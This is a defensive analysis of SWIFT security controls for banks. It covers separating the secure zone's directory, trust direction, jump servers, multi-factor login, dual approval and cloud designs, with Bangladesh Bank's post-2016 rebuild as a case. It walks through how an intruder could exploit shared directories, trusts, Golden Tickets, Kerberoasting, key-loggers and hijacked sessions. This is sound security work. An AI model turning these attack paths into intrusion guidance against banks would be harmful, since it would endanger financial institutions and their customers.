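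For banks that keep a shared login system, SWIFT suggests a set of alternative safeguards in the v2022 guidelines for control 1.5. It addresses them to institutions with a "high level of security programme maturity" and expects defences that both protect against and detect intruders who cross the zone's boundary. The bank may:

- put the login system in a zone with similar controls
- limit trust relationships between the enterprise and the zone, for example to one-way trusts
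- restrict the access of operators and administrators
- impose strong controls on privileged accounts
- give people read-only access where feasible
- keep verbose logs
- monitor activity centrally and actively look for intruders.

### Are the alternatives as strong?

One way to test these safeguards is to assume that an intruder already controls the corporate directory and ask which safeguards would still hinder the intruder.

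Moving the corporate directory's servers into a protected zone makes such a takeover less likely. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar tiered model, in which the accounts that control the directory never expose their credentials on less protected machines. It expects this to make many attacks much harder and some impossible. But every office PC still has to reach the directory, and an attack could start from any employee's account. A separate directory for the small bank's zone would need accounts for only eight people, plus a few for services. A well-run corporate directory may be hard to take over, but an attacker who succeeded could also take over any zone that relies on it.

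Controls on privileged accounts often depend on the directory they are supposed to protect. Suppose a bank grants administrators their rights for an hour at a time, after a manager approves the request. If the approval system identifies managers by their corporate accounts, an intruder who controls the directory can make the request as an administrator and approve it as a manager. Restricting accounts to read-only access has a similar weakness if directory groups determine which accounts are restricted, because the intruder can change the groups. A limit the bank sets in the messaging interface itself is more robust, but some accounts must still be able to create payments, and the intruder will look for those.

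Logs and monitoring can still work after an attacker takes control of the corporate directory, as long as the bank keeps them on systems that do not rely on it. But they only prevent a theft if staff respond in time. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, four payments left within 36 minutes around midnight, so a monitoring team would have had to notice an unusual login and stop the payments almost at once. If an intruder uses a real clerk's account during working hours, the team may see nothing unusual.

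Most of the alternatives make a takeover of the corporate directory less likely or easier to detect, while separate credentials still protect the zone after a takeover. The alternatives are therefore useful additions to a separate zone directory but weak replacements for it.

SWIFT seems to recognise the problem in a further condition at the end of the same guidelines. If the zone depends on shared functions outside the programme's scope, such as directory services, the bank must make sure that a compromise of those functions will not compromise the SWIFT systems. Taken literally, this rules out a zone that relies on the corporate directory alone to authenticate users. The bank would need another check that the directory cannot influence, such as a token verified by a server inside the zone. That check would in effect be a separate authentication system. An assessor who gives more weight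 to the list of safeguards than to this condition could still approve a shared directory.

With a separate directory for the zone, the bank has to update and monitor a second system, and someone has to close two accounts when a clerk leaves. If they forget the one in the zone, the former employee may still know a password that works there. With a shared directory, closing one account removes all access. For a zone with eight operators, checking the list of accounts by hand every month would take a few minutes, so the extra work seems small next to the protection. It is greater for a global bank with hundreds of operators in many countries, which is perhaps why SWIFT left the choice to each bank.

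### Which way does trust run?

Limiting trust relationships is the safeguard whose effect is easiest to get backwards, because access runs in the opposite direction to trust. A trust is a setting that lets one directory accept logins that another has checked, as Microsoft's *What Are Domain and Forest Trusts?* explains. If the zone's directory trusts the corporate one, people with corporate accounts can use machines in the zone, while a trust in the other direction lets people with zone accounts use machines in the office.

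Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory* confirms that a one-way trust gives access in only one direction. SWIFT's v2022 guidelines recommend one-way trusts as an example but don't specify which direction. A bank could therefore follow the example and still create a trust that admits every corporate account to the zone.

A bank can also create a trust by accident. Active Directory groups accounts and machines into domains, and one or more domains form a forest. Adding a domain to an existing forest creates a trust between that domain and its parent. Microsoft's *How Domain and Forest Trusts Work* specifies that this trust must run both ways and extend to the other domains in the forest. A domain called "swift" in the corporate forest would therefore be linked by trust to the corporate domains, even though an administrator might regard it as a separate directory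 because it has its own accounts and servers. To keep the zone's logins separate, the bank needs a separate forest or a different kind of login system.

A trust also requires servers on both sides of the firewall to communicate, and Microsoft does not support limiting some of this traffic to specific ports. The bank must either open a range of ports or carry the traffic through a tunnel. SWIFT normally expects only a few connections across the zone's boundary, and these are not among them.

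In *Whitepaper 67*, the German security company ERNW sensibly advises organisations to create trusts only in the directions they need, to justify each direction and to prefer one-way trusts. For a secure zone, though, which way a trust runs matters more than whether it runs one way or both.

### One intruder and four designs

Suppose an intruder has gained full control of the small bank's corporate directory and wants to send a forged payment. The bank uses only passwords, and its jump server, SWIFT machines and messaging interface all check logins with the directory that serves the zone. The bank could have arranged its directories in four ways:

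| Design | Accounts that work in the zone | Accounts that work in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directory | Corporate | Corporate |
| Zone trusts the corporate directory | Zone and corporate | Corporate |
| Corporate directory trusts the zone's | Zone | Corporate and zone |
| No trust | Zone | Corporate |

If the zone shares the corporate directory, an intruder who controls the directory can also take control of the zone's machines. They can add an account to the administrators' group and use it to enter the zone from a permitted PC. The SWIFT machines collect their settings from the directory through the firewall, so the intruder can also issue a setting that runs their program on those machines. To send a payment, they can log in as one clerk to create it and as another to approve it. Resetting the clerks' passwords would alert them the next morning, when their old ones stopped working,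 but the intruder can avoid this by forging login tickets. SecurityWeek lists this technique, known as Golden Ticket, among those in the agencies' guidance. The intruder can then use administrator rights to alter the records on the payment machine, as the thieves' malware did in Dhaka.

If the zone has its own directory but trusts the corporate one, the intruder faces a few more obstacles. Windows identifies each account and group by a security identifier, or SID, that shows which domain it came from. An account that has moved between domains can carry its old SIDs and keep its access. An intruder could abuse this by adding a zone administrator's SID to an account in the corporate directory. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Trusts* describes SID filtering as the defence, which removes SIDs that do not belong to the trusted side. Windows turns it on by default. Windows also rejects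 a login that arrives across the trust but lists the zone's own forest as its origin, according to Microsoft's *4.1.2.2 SID Filtering and Claims Transformation*.

SID filtering stops the intruder from posing as an account that belongs to the zone, but it cannot protect corporate accounts that the bank has given access to the zone. If the six clerks enter the zone with their office accounts, the intruder can log in as any of them and both create and approve a payment.

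By default, a trust between two forests lets every user in the trusted forest log in to shared resources throughout the other, as Microsoft explains. The bank can turn on a stricter setting, selective authentication, which admits only named accounts to named machines. This would stop an intruder who had stolen a marketing employee's password, but not one who controls the whole corporate directory, because they can log in as one of the named clerks.

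How much the intruder can do then depends heavily on which accounts the two administrators use. Microsoft's *Establishing Secure Collaboration with Other Forests* points out the risk of adding users from another forest to administrative groups. If the bank has added the administrators' office accounts to the zone's administrative groups, the intruder gains control of the zone's machines too. If the administrators have accounts only in the zone directory, the intruder can send payments as the clerks but would need some further weakness to alter the machines' records. The bank would then have a better chance of noticing the forged orders the next morning, though that may be too late to recover the money.

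The trust can also run the other way, so that the corporate directory trusts the zone's. The bank might choose this design to let its administrators manage office servers with their zone accounts. Corporate accounts do not work in the zone, so the intruder cannot log in there as a clerk, but the trust gives them other ways to attack the zone.

Microsoft's *Managing Trusts* explains that people can use an account from the trusted directory on a computer that belongs to the trusting one. At the small bank, an administrator could therefore log in to an office PC with a zone account. The intruder, who controls the office PCs through the directory, can install a key-logger and capture the password when the administrator types it. That password works inside the zone. People on the trusting side can also list the accounts on the trusted side, so the intruder can find out whom to target.

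The trust itself depends on a password that both directories store and that Windows changes every 30 days, according to Microsoft. An intruder with full control of the corporate directory can extract it. The zone directory has an account for the trust that uses the same password, so the intruder may be able to log in there as that account. SecurityWeek lists "one-way domain trust bypass" as a common technique. The trust account has few rights, but an ordinary account is enough to start Kerberoasting. Whether the intruder gets further depends on how strong the zone's service passwords are. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends accounts with automatically managed 120-character passwords or, where that is impossible, passwords of at least 30 characters.

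With no trust in either direction, an intruder who controls the corporate directory still has no right to log in to the zone. The intruder can take over the six permitted PCs and reach the jump server's login screen, but then needs a valid zone password. They may capture one with a key-logger the next time a clerk logs in from an office PC. They could also try sending false payment instructions from the accounting system, which would not require a zone account.

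The intruder's easiest way in may be through a clerk who uses the same password in both directories. The intruder can copy all the hashes from the corporate directory, work out the weaker passwords and try them at the jump server. Windows calculates its standard password hash from the password alone, so a reused password has the same hash in both directories. If a service in the zone accepts a login based on the hash, the intruder doesn't need to work out the password. One clerk's password opens only that clerk's account, but two clerks who reuse theirs could give the intruder both the accounts needed to create and approve a payment.

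Under the v2022 rule, reusing a corporate password in the zone is a failure of separation even if the bank runs two unconnected directories, because the corporate directory then stores a hash that works inside the zone. A policy against reuse is hard to check, since each directory holds only its own passwords. The bank could generate the zone passwords itself so that staff cannot choose ones they already use. It could also copy the corporate hashes into the zone and compare the two sets there, since comparing them on the office network would expose the zone's hashes to an intruder on that network.

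### Services that can give the zone away

A zone with its own directory still needs other services, and some of them hold credentials. SWIFT's v2022 guidelines for control 1.5, in the part that Securitm reproduces, list asset management, databases, storage, security services such as patching, and network services such as name resolution and time. The bank has to analyse where these services connect to the zone and make sure they don't store the zone's authenticators outside it, in any form, except in another zone with similar controls. Several secure zones may share the same services, so a bank that already has a protected update server for its other payment systems doesn't need a separate one for SWIFT.

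A vulnerability scanner often logs in to each machine as an administrator to list the installed software and find missing updates. If the bank also uses its office scanner for the zone, the scanner has to hold an administrator's password for the SWIFT machines. An intruder who takes over the scanner gets that password without breaking into the zone's directory.

SWIFT does not forbid a shared scanner, but it asks the bank to monitor any credentials that work across both environments and check that they are used only when and where expected. *Testing SWIFT systems in a more secure world*, by the security company WithSecure, mentions this arrangement but does not recommend it. It also notes that SWIFT's rules allow short-lived access for security tests. A bank could do the same for its scanner by enabling the account an hour before the scan and disabling it afterwards. An intruder would then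 have much less time to use the password, but a scanner inside the zone would avoid the problem.

If the zone directory runs on a virtual machine whose disk is on the bank's general storage system, a storage administrator may be able to copy the disk and extract every password hash. Shared folders are a more ordinary danger. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that intruders search them for carelessly saved credentials, for instance in a script that restarts a server at night.

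Other services can endanger the zone without storing its passwords. An intruder who controls name resolution, which turns a machine's name into a network address, can send users to a false login page and collect what they type. AWS warns that advanced attackers may also use name lookups to carry data out of a network that has no other internet access. Patching is more dangerous still, because an intruder who controls an update server with administrator access to the SWIFT machines can install malware on them. A bank that checked only for stored authenticators might miss this, so it also has to apply SWIFT's broader condition that a compromise of a shared service must not compromise the SWIFT systems. The small bank collects its updates from inside the zone and checks their signatures, so its office update server needs no account on the SWIFT machines.

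The firewall's administrator accounts also need to be separate from the corporate directory. Even with no trust between the directories, an intruder who could log in to the firewall with a corporate account could bypass the jump server and look for a machine in the zone with a missing update. The v2022 guidelines for control 1.1, in Securitm's copy, place the firewall's login system in a secure zone with similar controls.

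This seems to conflict with the guidelines for control 1.5, where SWIFT mentions shared firewall management as something a bank might have. The two are compatible if the bank shares the staff and the management software but not the login system. The same team could manage all the bank's firewalls, but log in to the zone's firewall with accounts from a protected directory.

The administrators of a virtualisation platform that hosts the zone also need accounts outside the corporate directory. Otherwise an intruder who controls the corporate directory can use the platform to copy the zone directory's disk, even if neither directory trusts the other.

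## How operators and administrators enter the zone

Separate credentials stop an intruder who controls the corporate directory from simply logging in to the zone. But the small bank's clerks still work at office PCs, and how they get from there to the messaging interface determines what an intruder on one of those PCs can do.

SWIFT's v2022 guidelines, in the copy on Securitm, allow staff to use a dedicated PC inside the zone, connect from an ordinary office PC through a jump server, or reach a single web interface from an ordinary PC's browser. That text belongs to control 1.5, which covers customer connectors, but IBM's *Environment protection*, part of the documentation for its payment software, lists the same three options for a messaging interface. The rules have probably changed little since v2022. According to BDO, the main changes in v2026 concern back-office traffic and connectors,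 and usd AG still lists the controls on administrator accounts, multi-factor login, access rights and stored passwords under their old numbers.

### Three ways in

A dedicated PC is the safest of the three and the least convenient. Staff use it only for work in the zone, and v2022 bans email and general web browsing on it, according to the text of control 1.4 on Securitm. A fake job application cannot arrive there by email, and nobody types a zone password on an office machine. The bank has to buy and maintain extra PCs, and a clerk who also needs email has to keep a second machine or walk to another room. The weak point is malware that arrives another way, such as on a USB drive, because it is already behind the zone's firewall.

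A jump server lets staff use the secure zone from their desks. It runs a desktop for them inside the zone, or inside another zone with similar controls, and sends a picture of that desktop to the office PC. The PC sends back keystrokes and mouse clicks. The payment software doesn't have to run on the office PC, and the bank has one entrance to guard. SWIFT wants the jump server to have logging switched on, no unnecessary software and no internet access. The bank pays for at least one more server, and if it fails, nobody who depends on it can work. The weak point of this setup is the office PC.

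The browser design is probably the cheapest. A clerk opens the payment system's web page from an office PC and logs in with a second factor. The web interface sits in the zone, ideally separated from the software that carries the messages. Staff can reach only that one application, and v2022 forbids them to administer operating systems this way. However, the PC connects to the application without a jump server, so malware on the PC can probe the web page for flaws.

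SWIFT therefore wants the bank to control internet access on these PCs. Staff can browse the web on a remote machine instead, or the bank can let the PCs open only approved sites. A third option is to block only a list of known dangerous sites, but this is the weakest because a site that an attacker set up yesterday won't be on the list.

### A payment clerk logs in

At the small bank, a clerk who wants to create a payment goes through five checks:

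1. She logs in to her office PC, and the corporate directory checks her office password. This gives her no access to the zone.
2. She opens a session to the jump server. The firewall checks that the connection comes from one of the six approved PCs and goes to the jump server's remote-screen service.
3. The jump server asks for her zone account and password. The zone directory checks both, and the jump server checks that she is on its list of permitted operators.
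4. On the jump server's desktop, she opens the messaging interface and enters another password and a code from a token. The interface checks the password, and an authentication server in the zone checks the code.
5. The messaging interface looks up her role and lets her create payments but not approve them.

The code in the fourth step satisfies control 4.2, on multi-factor authentication. An operator must present at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they have or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. A key-logger can capture the one-time code as easily as the password, but the code soon expires.

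The bank must ask for the second factor at one or more stages. For payment staff, the v2022 guidelines on Securitm rank the payment application as the strongest place for it, followed by the jump server and then the login to a dedicated PC. This is probably because an intruder who reaches the zone by another route, such as a tampered software update, bypasses the jump server but still has to log in to the application.

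The second factor must also come from a different device than the PC where the clerk types her password. Under the guidelines, a code-generating app on that same PC is not enough, though a bank can argue for one if it adds safeguards such as a PIN. SWIFT recommends keeping the authentication server in the zone where possible.

### An administrator logs in

The small bank's two administrators use a dedicated PC in a locked room. If the bank wants to let them use a jump server so that they don't have to come in on weekends, SWIFT allows two arrangements in v2022. The bank can set up a second jump server for administrators only, with multi-factor login. Or it can let them share the clerks' server, provided that each administrator's access is temporary and approved, and that the bank records the session.

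Sharing a jump server between operators and administrators is risky because it brings the most powerful credentials onto the machine that most people use. An intruder who took over the server from a clerk's session could wait for an administrator to log in and steal the password from the server's memory. Temporary access shortens the period in which this can happen, but a separate server for administrators avoids it.

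If the bank chooses the shared server, an administrator who wants to install an update first asks for two hours' access to one payment machine. Her colleague approves the request in a system that uses zone accounts. The approval system then enables her administrator account.

She connects from her office PC, which the bank has added to the firewall's list. The jump server passes her password to the zone directory and her code to the authentication server, and starts recording the session. From there she connects to the payment machine, which accepts administrative connections only from expected addresses and on expected ports. The machine's operating system checks that her account has administrator rights and logs her use of them. After two hours, the approval system disables the account again. On a separate jump server, she would go through the same login checks, but without the approval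 or recording.

Control 1.2 requires administrators to use their privileged accounts only for jobs that need them, such as installing software, and ordinary accounts the rest of the time. The Secure Controls Framework reproduces this requirement from v2025. The v2022 guidelines on Securitm also give each administrator a personal account and limit the use of built-in accounts, such as "root" on Linux, to emergencies and tasks that require them. If administrators shared "root", the log would not show which of them had changed a setting.

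Outside security testers also need access to the zone, and banks often forget to plan for it. WithSecure suggests either a temporary firewall rule for the tester's laptop or a workstation with the testing tools already installed, which the bank switches on only for the test.

### Working from home

Under v2022, an administrator on call at home first logs in to a VPN, an encrypted connection into the bank's network, and then enters the zone by the same route as local staff. The guidelines for control 1.5 only recommend a second factor for the VPN, but those for control 4.2 call for one in remote administration, generally at the VPN login. She can log in with her office account because the VPN connects her only to the office network.

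SWIFT leaves any further protection to the bank's risk assessment. It suggests a jump server reserved for remote staff, a leased line or a virtual desktop, which runs in the bank's data centre and appears on the screen at home. Under the guidelines for control 1.2, a virtual desktop needs the same protection as an ordinary operator PC, and the bank also has to plan for the loss or compromise of the device at home. This applies to staff who use their own laptops. SWIFT links that arrangement to the pandemic and neither forbids it nor describes it in detail.

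### What a stolen login can do

Some intruders will get a working login despite these checks, so Control 5.1 limits what they can do with it. Under the v2022 text on Securitm, only people with a continuing need have accounts in the zone, and each account has only the rights its owner's routine work requires. An intruder with a clerk's stolen login therefore can't install software or open the firewall. The bank removes access promptly when someone leaves or changes jobs, and reviews all accounts at least once a year.

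Under Control 5.2, the bank records who holds each token, reviews the list at least yearly and recalls tokens that people no longer need. Staff also remove tokens from the computer when they are not using them, according to the guidelines on Securitm. This matters most for USB tokens, because malware may be able to use one that a clerk leaves in her PC overnight. With a separate token, a person has to read the code and type it in.

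Control 5.4 covers passwords that people write down or save. The bank keeps paper copies in a sealed, tamper-evident envelope in a safe and logs who opens it. The envelope might hold an emergency administrator password, which the bank changes after each use. The bank encrypts digital copies, puts them behind a login and never writes passwords into scripts. SWIFT also applies the control to ordinary accounts, because an intruder can combine the login of someone who creates payments with that of someone who approves them. Even an account that can only monitor the system helps an intruder learn how it works, according to the text on Securitm.

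### Two people for every payment

Control 5.1 also forbids one person from both submitting and approving a payment. Under this rule, often called four-eyes, an intruder needs a second login or an approver who doesn't check the payment closely.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of stealing any particular clerk's login, and success with one clerk doesn't affect the chances with another. The small bank has six clerks and could organise their work in three ways:

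| Rule | Logins the intruder needs | Calculation | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clerk can send a payment alone | Any one | 1 − 0.9⁶ | 47% |
| Any clerk can create a payment and any other can approve it | Any two | 1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ | 11% |
| Three clerks only create payments and three only approve them | One from each group | (1 − 0.9³)² | 7% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the assumption of independence is the larger problem. That assumption fits an intruder who tricks clerks one at a time. An intruder who controls the corporate directory can put a key-logger on all six PCs in one afternoon, and will then probably capture every password. A second approver helps much less against this kind of intruder, the kind the zone is designed to stop.

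Someone who can create accounts could also get around the rule by inventing both a clerk and an approver. SWIFT therefore wants two people involved in changes to access rights and security settings on the messaging interface, the communication interface and the hardware security modules. It also separates the administrator of an application from its security officer, and the network administrator from the operating system administrator. The small bank's two administrators can cover these four roles only if each takes one from each pair. But neither can fill in for the other, so when one is on holiday the bank needs a trained third person or has to use its emergency procedure.

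Administrator rights over the operating system are harder to contain. SWIFT's *The Evolving Cyber Threat to the Banking Community* describes attackers who had obtained administrator credentials at one bank and altered the login function of its messaging interface to stop it enforcing multi-factor authentication. They then copied prepared payment messages into the interface. Malware that can disable the login check can probably disable the check on approvals too. Multi-factor login and a second approver therefore protect payments only while the bank keeps intruders out of the administrator accounts on those machines.

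### When malware uses an open session

An intruder who controls the clerk's office PC may not need to steal her login. The PC is on the corporate network, and a compromised workstation is a common starting point for attacks on payment systems, according to WithSecure's *Defending SWIFT payment systems from attack*. Malware on the PC can wait until she has passed all five checks, then send its own keystrokes and clicks through her session. The jump server has no reliable way to tell these from hers, because they come from the right PC in a session she opened herself.

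Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls this arrangement "browse-up", meaning that someone controls a trusted system from a less trusted device. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* (2019) puts it first among six common designs to avoid. The agency says that a jump server cannot make an untrusted PC trustworthy, and that malware can hijack a session even if the user logged in with two factors. It adds that jump servers do make activity easier to monitor and expose fewer services to the outside. SWIFT recognises part of the problem in control 2.6, whose text on Securitm says that unusual activity is harder to detect in a person's session than in traffic between two programs.

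Several of the zone's strongest protections don't stop malware on the user's PC. The malware doesn't need a zone account, so a separate directory doesn't block it. Encrypting the session, as control 2.6 requires, protects traffic crossing the network but not on the PC, where the session ends. A second factor at login doesn't help either, because the malware can act after the user has logged in.

A second factor at the moment of approval is more useful, and SWIFT says banks may consider extra factors for the most sensitive functions. Even then, malware could show the approver one payment while submitting another, unless the token displays the amount and payee on its own screen. Locking idle sessions, also part of control 2.6, makes it harder for an attacker to use a session left open overnight, but does little against malware that acts while the clerk is at lunch or keeps the session active.

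The bank can also try to keep malware off the office PC, but v2022 has two gaps. Its limits on administrator accounts are only advisory for ordinary operator PCs. SWIFT also strongly recommends controlling those PCs' internet access, but a bank that reaches its own SWIFT systems through a jump server can meet control 1.4 without doing so if the jump server has no internet access and staff log in with a second factor. NCSC considers these two measures unable to make up for an untrusted PC. A bank that relies on this exception therefore accepts the risk of a hijacked session.

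NCSC's alternative is "browse-down". Staff work on a clean PC that connects to the trusted system, and open email and websites in a separate virtual machine or on a remote computer. This can use the same remote-screen technology as a jump server, but the risky activity happens on the machine being viewed, not the one staff are working from. If an attachment infects the email machine, the malware still has to break out of it to reach the PC that controls the payments.

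The case for giving administrators a clean PC seems strong, since an intruder who hijacked one session could gain control of the payment machine. The small bank would do better to keep its locked room and accept the Saturday call-outs. Moving all six clerks to dedicated PCs may be too much, but the bank could move only the approvers. Clerks would create payments from their desks through the jump server, and the approvers would release them from a PC inside the zone. Malware in the office could then create a false payment but not approve it, and the payment would go out only if the approver failed to check it against the invoice.

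## How banks have built the zone

Banks publish very little about their secure zones, since a network plan would help an intruder. Most of the evidence comes from designs that cloud companies publish for their customers, from firms that assess SWIFT users, and from a few banks whose problems became public. The cloud companies' designs show what a bank could build, but a bank may change a good deal of a design before putting it into use.

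### Four forms

A bank can build a zone just for its SWIFT systems, add them to a zone it already has, connect through a service provider, or build the zone in a public cloud. These options overlap, since a cloud zone may also hold only SWIFT systems.

| Form | Who runs the login system | Machines that share the zone | What the bank still has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone for SWIFT systems only | The bank, with a directory for this zone | SWIFT systems, jump server, dedicated PCs | Everything, including the server room |
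| Enlarged production or payments zone | The bank, with a directory for the larger zone | The same, plus card systems, for example | Everything, with equivalent protection for the other systems |
| Service provider | The provider for its payment service, the bank for its own machines | Only the bank's connector, if it has one | Operators' PCs and accounts, and any connector |
| Public cloud | The bank, often through the cloud company's identity service | Virtual machines in a separate cloud account | The cloud account, the virtual machines and any equipment outside the cloud |

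The small bank with eight operators uses the first form, so it has few machines and accounts to check. But to protect that handful of machines, it pays for a firewall, a directory, a jump server and backups, and its two administrators have to know how all four work.

A bank can spread that cost over more systems by enlarging the zone. SWIFT's v2022 guidelines, in Securitm's copy, suggest using a production environment, a back-office environment or a payment systems zone. Suppose a larger bank already has a payments zone with 40 servers and ten administrators. If it moved its SWIFT systems there, they would gain a working boundary and staff on call at night. But they would share a directory that has ten administrators instead of two, and an intruder who got into a card server would already be past the firewall.

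A bank that uses a service provider no longer runs the messaging interface itself, and the provider's specialists may protect it better than a small bank could. But the bank has to trust their work, and an intruder who breaks into the provider may reach many banks at once. A clerk's stolen login is still dangerous because the provider will accept payments from whoever uses it.

A bank that sends payments to its provider automatically also has to protect the software that does so. usd AG says the mandatory controls for customer connectors under v2026 include security updates, physical security and multi-factor login. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that sells help with SWIFT compliance, says 14 of the 32 controls apply to the simpler client connectors. It reports that institutions often cannot name every system that handles their SWIFT data, and tend to forget old middleware, scripts and file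 transfers. The company has an interest in finding such problems, but this one is plausible, because a script that someone wrote years ago to send a payment file every evening is easy to overlook.

SWIFT offers a hosted messaging service called Alliance Cloud. Microsoft's *SWIFT Alliance Cloud on Azure* describes how a bank can connect to it from Azure, Microsoft's public cloud. The bank runs the SWIFT Integration Layer, which links its own systems to the service, while SWIFT configures the virtual firewall that leads to its network. The bank is responsible for the cloud resources the firewall runs on but cannot see the firewall's settings. AWS, in its guidance for Alliance Cloud, treats the software on the bank's side as optional.

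### A zone on Azure

Microsoft also publishes a design for banks that want to use Azure to run Alliance Access, the messaging interface that Bangladesh Bank used. Microsoft recommends two subscriptions, which are separately administered sets of cloud resources, one for the SWIFT software and one for the connection to SWIFT's network. Back-office applications run outside both.

The first subscription has three virtual machines:

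- Alliance Web Platform, which provides the web pages that staff use
- Alliance Access, with its message database
- SWIFTNet Link and Alliance Gateway, which pass messages to SWIFT's network.

Microsoft places these components in separate subnets, or network segments, with rules for the traffic between them. Payment staff can reach only the web platform. This design is stricter than v2022 requires. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the web pages would have to get past another set of rules to reach the message database.

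However, Microsoft also suggests that a bank might run the web platform and Alliance Access on one virtual machine, so that fewer components can fail. This would remove that inner barrier.

*SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework (v2022) on AWS*, the paper that includes AWS's *Requirement 1* guide, gives more detail on the rules. It was last revised in October 2022. In the design in AWS (2024), the database accepts connections only from the messaging interface, and only on one port, while traffic to SWIFT's own addresses is allowed on every port. AWS's virtual firewalls also allow all outgoing traffic until the customer restricts it, so a bank that set only the incoming rules would leave a way to carry data out.

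Administrators can enter the Azure zone through Azure Bastion, which opens a remote session from the Azure portal, Microsoft's website for managing cloud resources. The bank can require a second factor, accept logins only from certain network addresses and open the necessary port only when someone needs it. Microsoft also lists remote desktop connections over the internet as an option, but these would be hard to reconcile with SWIFT's limits on internet access.

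Those administrators need accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, which many organisations link to their corporate directory. Microsoft notes that SWIFT's framework recommends a separate identity system. It suggests that a bank with linked directories create a second tenant, a separate Entra directory with its own accounts. By default, administrators can use Entra accounts to manage the cloud resources but not to log in to the virtual machines, so the bank also has to plan a login system for those machines.

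A bank that moves its SWIFT systems to the cloud may still need physical equipment. Microsoft's *SWIFT Alliance Connect in Azure* covers a version of SWIFT's network connection in which the hardware security modules and VPN boxes stay on the bank's premises or in a shared data centre. If the accounting system stays there too, its payment instructions have to travel between that site and the cloud. AWS recommends encrypting that link. BDO reports that the first phase of SWIFT's control on back-office traffic became mandatory in v2026.

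### How control of the cloud account crosses the boundary

In a bank's own server room, the firewall, disks and servers are separate equipment, and different people may look after them, but in a public cloud the bank manages them all through one account. Someone with full rights over that account can bypass the zone's firewall, as a hypervisor's administrator can. They can use the cloud company's management system to loosen a firewall rule, connect the zone to the internet, copy a disk or run a command on a machine.

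AWS's designs replace the jump server with Session Manager, a service that opens a command line on a virtual machine from a web browser. The bank no longer has to maintain and update a jump server, but access to the zone now depends on the AWS login, which makes the account especially important to protect.

For a typical company, AWS's 2022 paper recommends "a federated login to AWS from the corporate identity provider". Staff log in with their office accounts, and the corporate system vouches for them to AWS. If the small bank followed this advice, an intruder who controlled its corporate directory could get into the zone in four steps:

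1. The intruder takes over the office account of one of the two administrators.
2. The corporate login system confirms to AWS that the administrator has logged in.
3. AWS gives the intruder the administrator's rights over the SWIFT machines.
4. The intruder opens a Session Manager session on the messaging interface's machine.

The bank could require a second factor, as AWS recommends. But with federated login, the corporate system usually checks that factor and reports the result, so an intruder who controls that system may be able to report a check that never happened. The intruder would still need an operator's login to create a payment in the normal way, but could start tampering with the software and its records, as the thieves did in Dhaka.

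This arrangement seems to conflict with SWIFT's v2022 rule on login systems outside the zone, because an ordinary corporate login system is not in a similarly protected zone and there is no second check inside the secure zone. On AWS, a bank can avoid the problem by giving the zone's administrators a separate identity provider, much as Microsoft suggests a separate tenant on Azure.

The root user and the bank's central AWS account need the same care. Every AWS account has a root user, its original owner login, which can enter the zone through Session Manager by default. AWS advises banks to protect it with a second factor and describes a policy that blocks it. The bank sets such policies from the central account, which governs all its others, so anyone who controls the central account can remove the policies. If office IT staff run the central account with their corporate logins, the zone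 still depends on the corporate directory.

AWS also advises banks to let people log in to the servers only in emergencies. Instead, administrators prepare a new version of the server, and an automated process tests and installs it. This leaves fewer administrator passwords to steal and makes unplanned changes easier to spot. An intruder would then try to change what the automated process installs, so the bank has to treat that process as part of the zone.

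The newer AWS guidance for Alliance Message Hub, a messaging interface for banks with heavy traffic, keeps the same form of administrator access. It places the systems in private subnets across two groups of data centres but does not specify where the administrators' accounts should come from. Both cloud companies' designs can support a secure zone, but a bank that copied only AWS's network diagram could fail to separate its credentials.

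### Bangladesh Bank's long rebuild

Published figures for the cost of a secure zone are scarce. Microsoft refers customers to its pricing calculator, which can estimate the cloud bill but not the staff time. Bangladesh Bank provides the clearest public record of how long the work can take, though a criminal investigation made its case unusual.

After the theft, Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed stopped relying on SWIFT messages alone. A Reuters story in Fortune (2016) reports that before Fed officials acted on a payment order, they had to telephone one of two or three Bangladesh Bank officials whose voice samples they held. At least with the technology of the time, an intruder with every password in the bank could not have answered that call convincingly. By August 2016 the bank was discussing a return to normal, but a senior official said it needed more time to improve its system.

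SWIFT's *Joint Statement* (2017) says that in July 2017 Bangladesh Bank, the New York Fed and SWIFT reviewed progress on rebuilding the bank's SWIFT systems. In February 2019, SWIFT signed an agreement to help with the work, according to Arab News' *SWIFT says helping Bangladesh Bank rebuild network after cyber heist* (2019).

Nearly three years later, the rebuild was still unfinished. The Business Standard's *Reserve heist takes BB back to manual foreign payment*, from late 2021, describes how staff sent a SWIFT message, confirmed it by email and then telephoned the recipient from a designated number. The bank made 50 to 200 foreign payments a day. If each needed its own three-minute call, 200 payments would take ten hours on the phone. The Fed had to assign someone to handle the confirmations and had already cut the number of days it would deal with Bangladesh Bank. On the other days, Bangladesh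 Bank paid a commercial bank to make its payments. The Fed warned that it would stop dealing with Bangladesh Bank altogether if the rebuild was not complete by June 2022.

Ahmed Jamal, the bank's deputy governor, blamed the delay on the investigation. He said that the bank had bought the equipment, but that SWIFT would not send staff to install it unless the police guaranteed not to harass them, which the police refused to do. The police had publicly accused SWIFT's technicians of leaving the payment system exposed, so its fear is understandable. SWIFT told the newspaper only that it was still working with the bank and was ready to support it.

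Staff set up part of the system with SWIFT's help over the phone. In May 2021 the bank hired an auditor to check it within 78 days, but six months later the auditor had not delivered a report. The bank opened a cybersecurity unit only in 2020, and a senior official said the bank had advertised three times for an expert to work there without finding a suitable candidate.

Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh Bank moves to tighten SWIFT security with AML tools* reports that the bank's new SWIFT system had yet to go live in 2026, though it is unclear whether this was the rebuild agreed in 2019 or a later replacement. KPMG Bangladesh inspected the SWIFT server in 2025 and made 15 observations, including that the bank had not reviewed the risks to the system and that nobody had formally approved the firewall rules or the virtualisation design. The rules may have been sound, but the bank could not show that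 anyone responsible had checked them, nine years after intruders reached the payment machine from elsewhere on its network.

Bangladesh Bank has since approved both and introduced controls on user access and administrator accounts, according to Bonik Barta. It has also bought software that screens payments for signs of money laundering. A government review committee believes such software would have blocked the 2016 transfers. That seems doubtful if the software mainly checks names against sanctions lists, as the newspaper describes, because the thieves' accounts in Manila were in the names of invented people.

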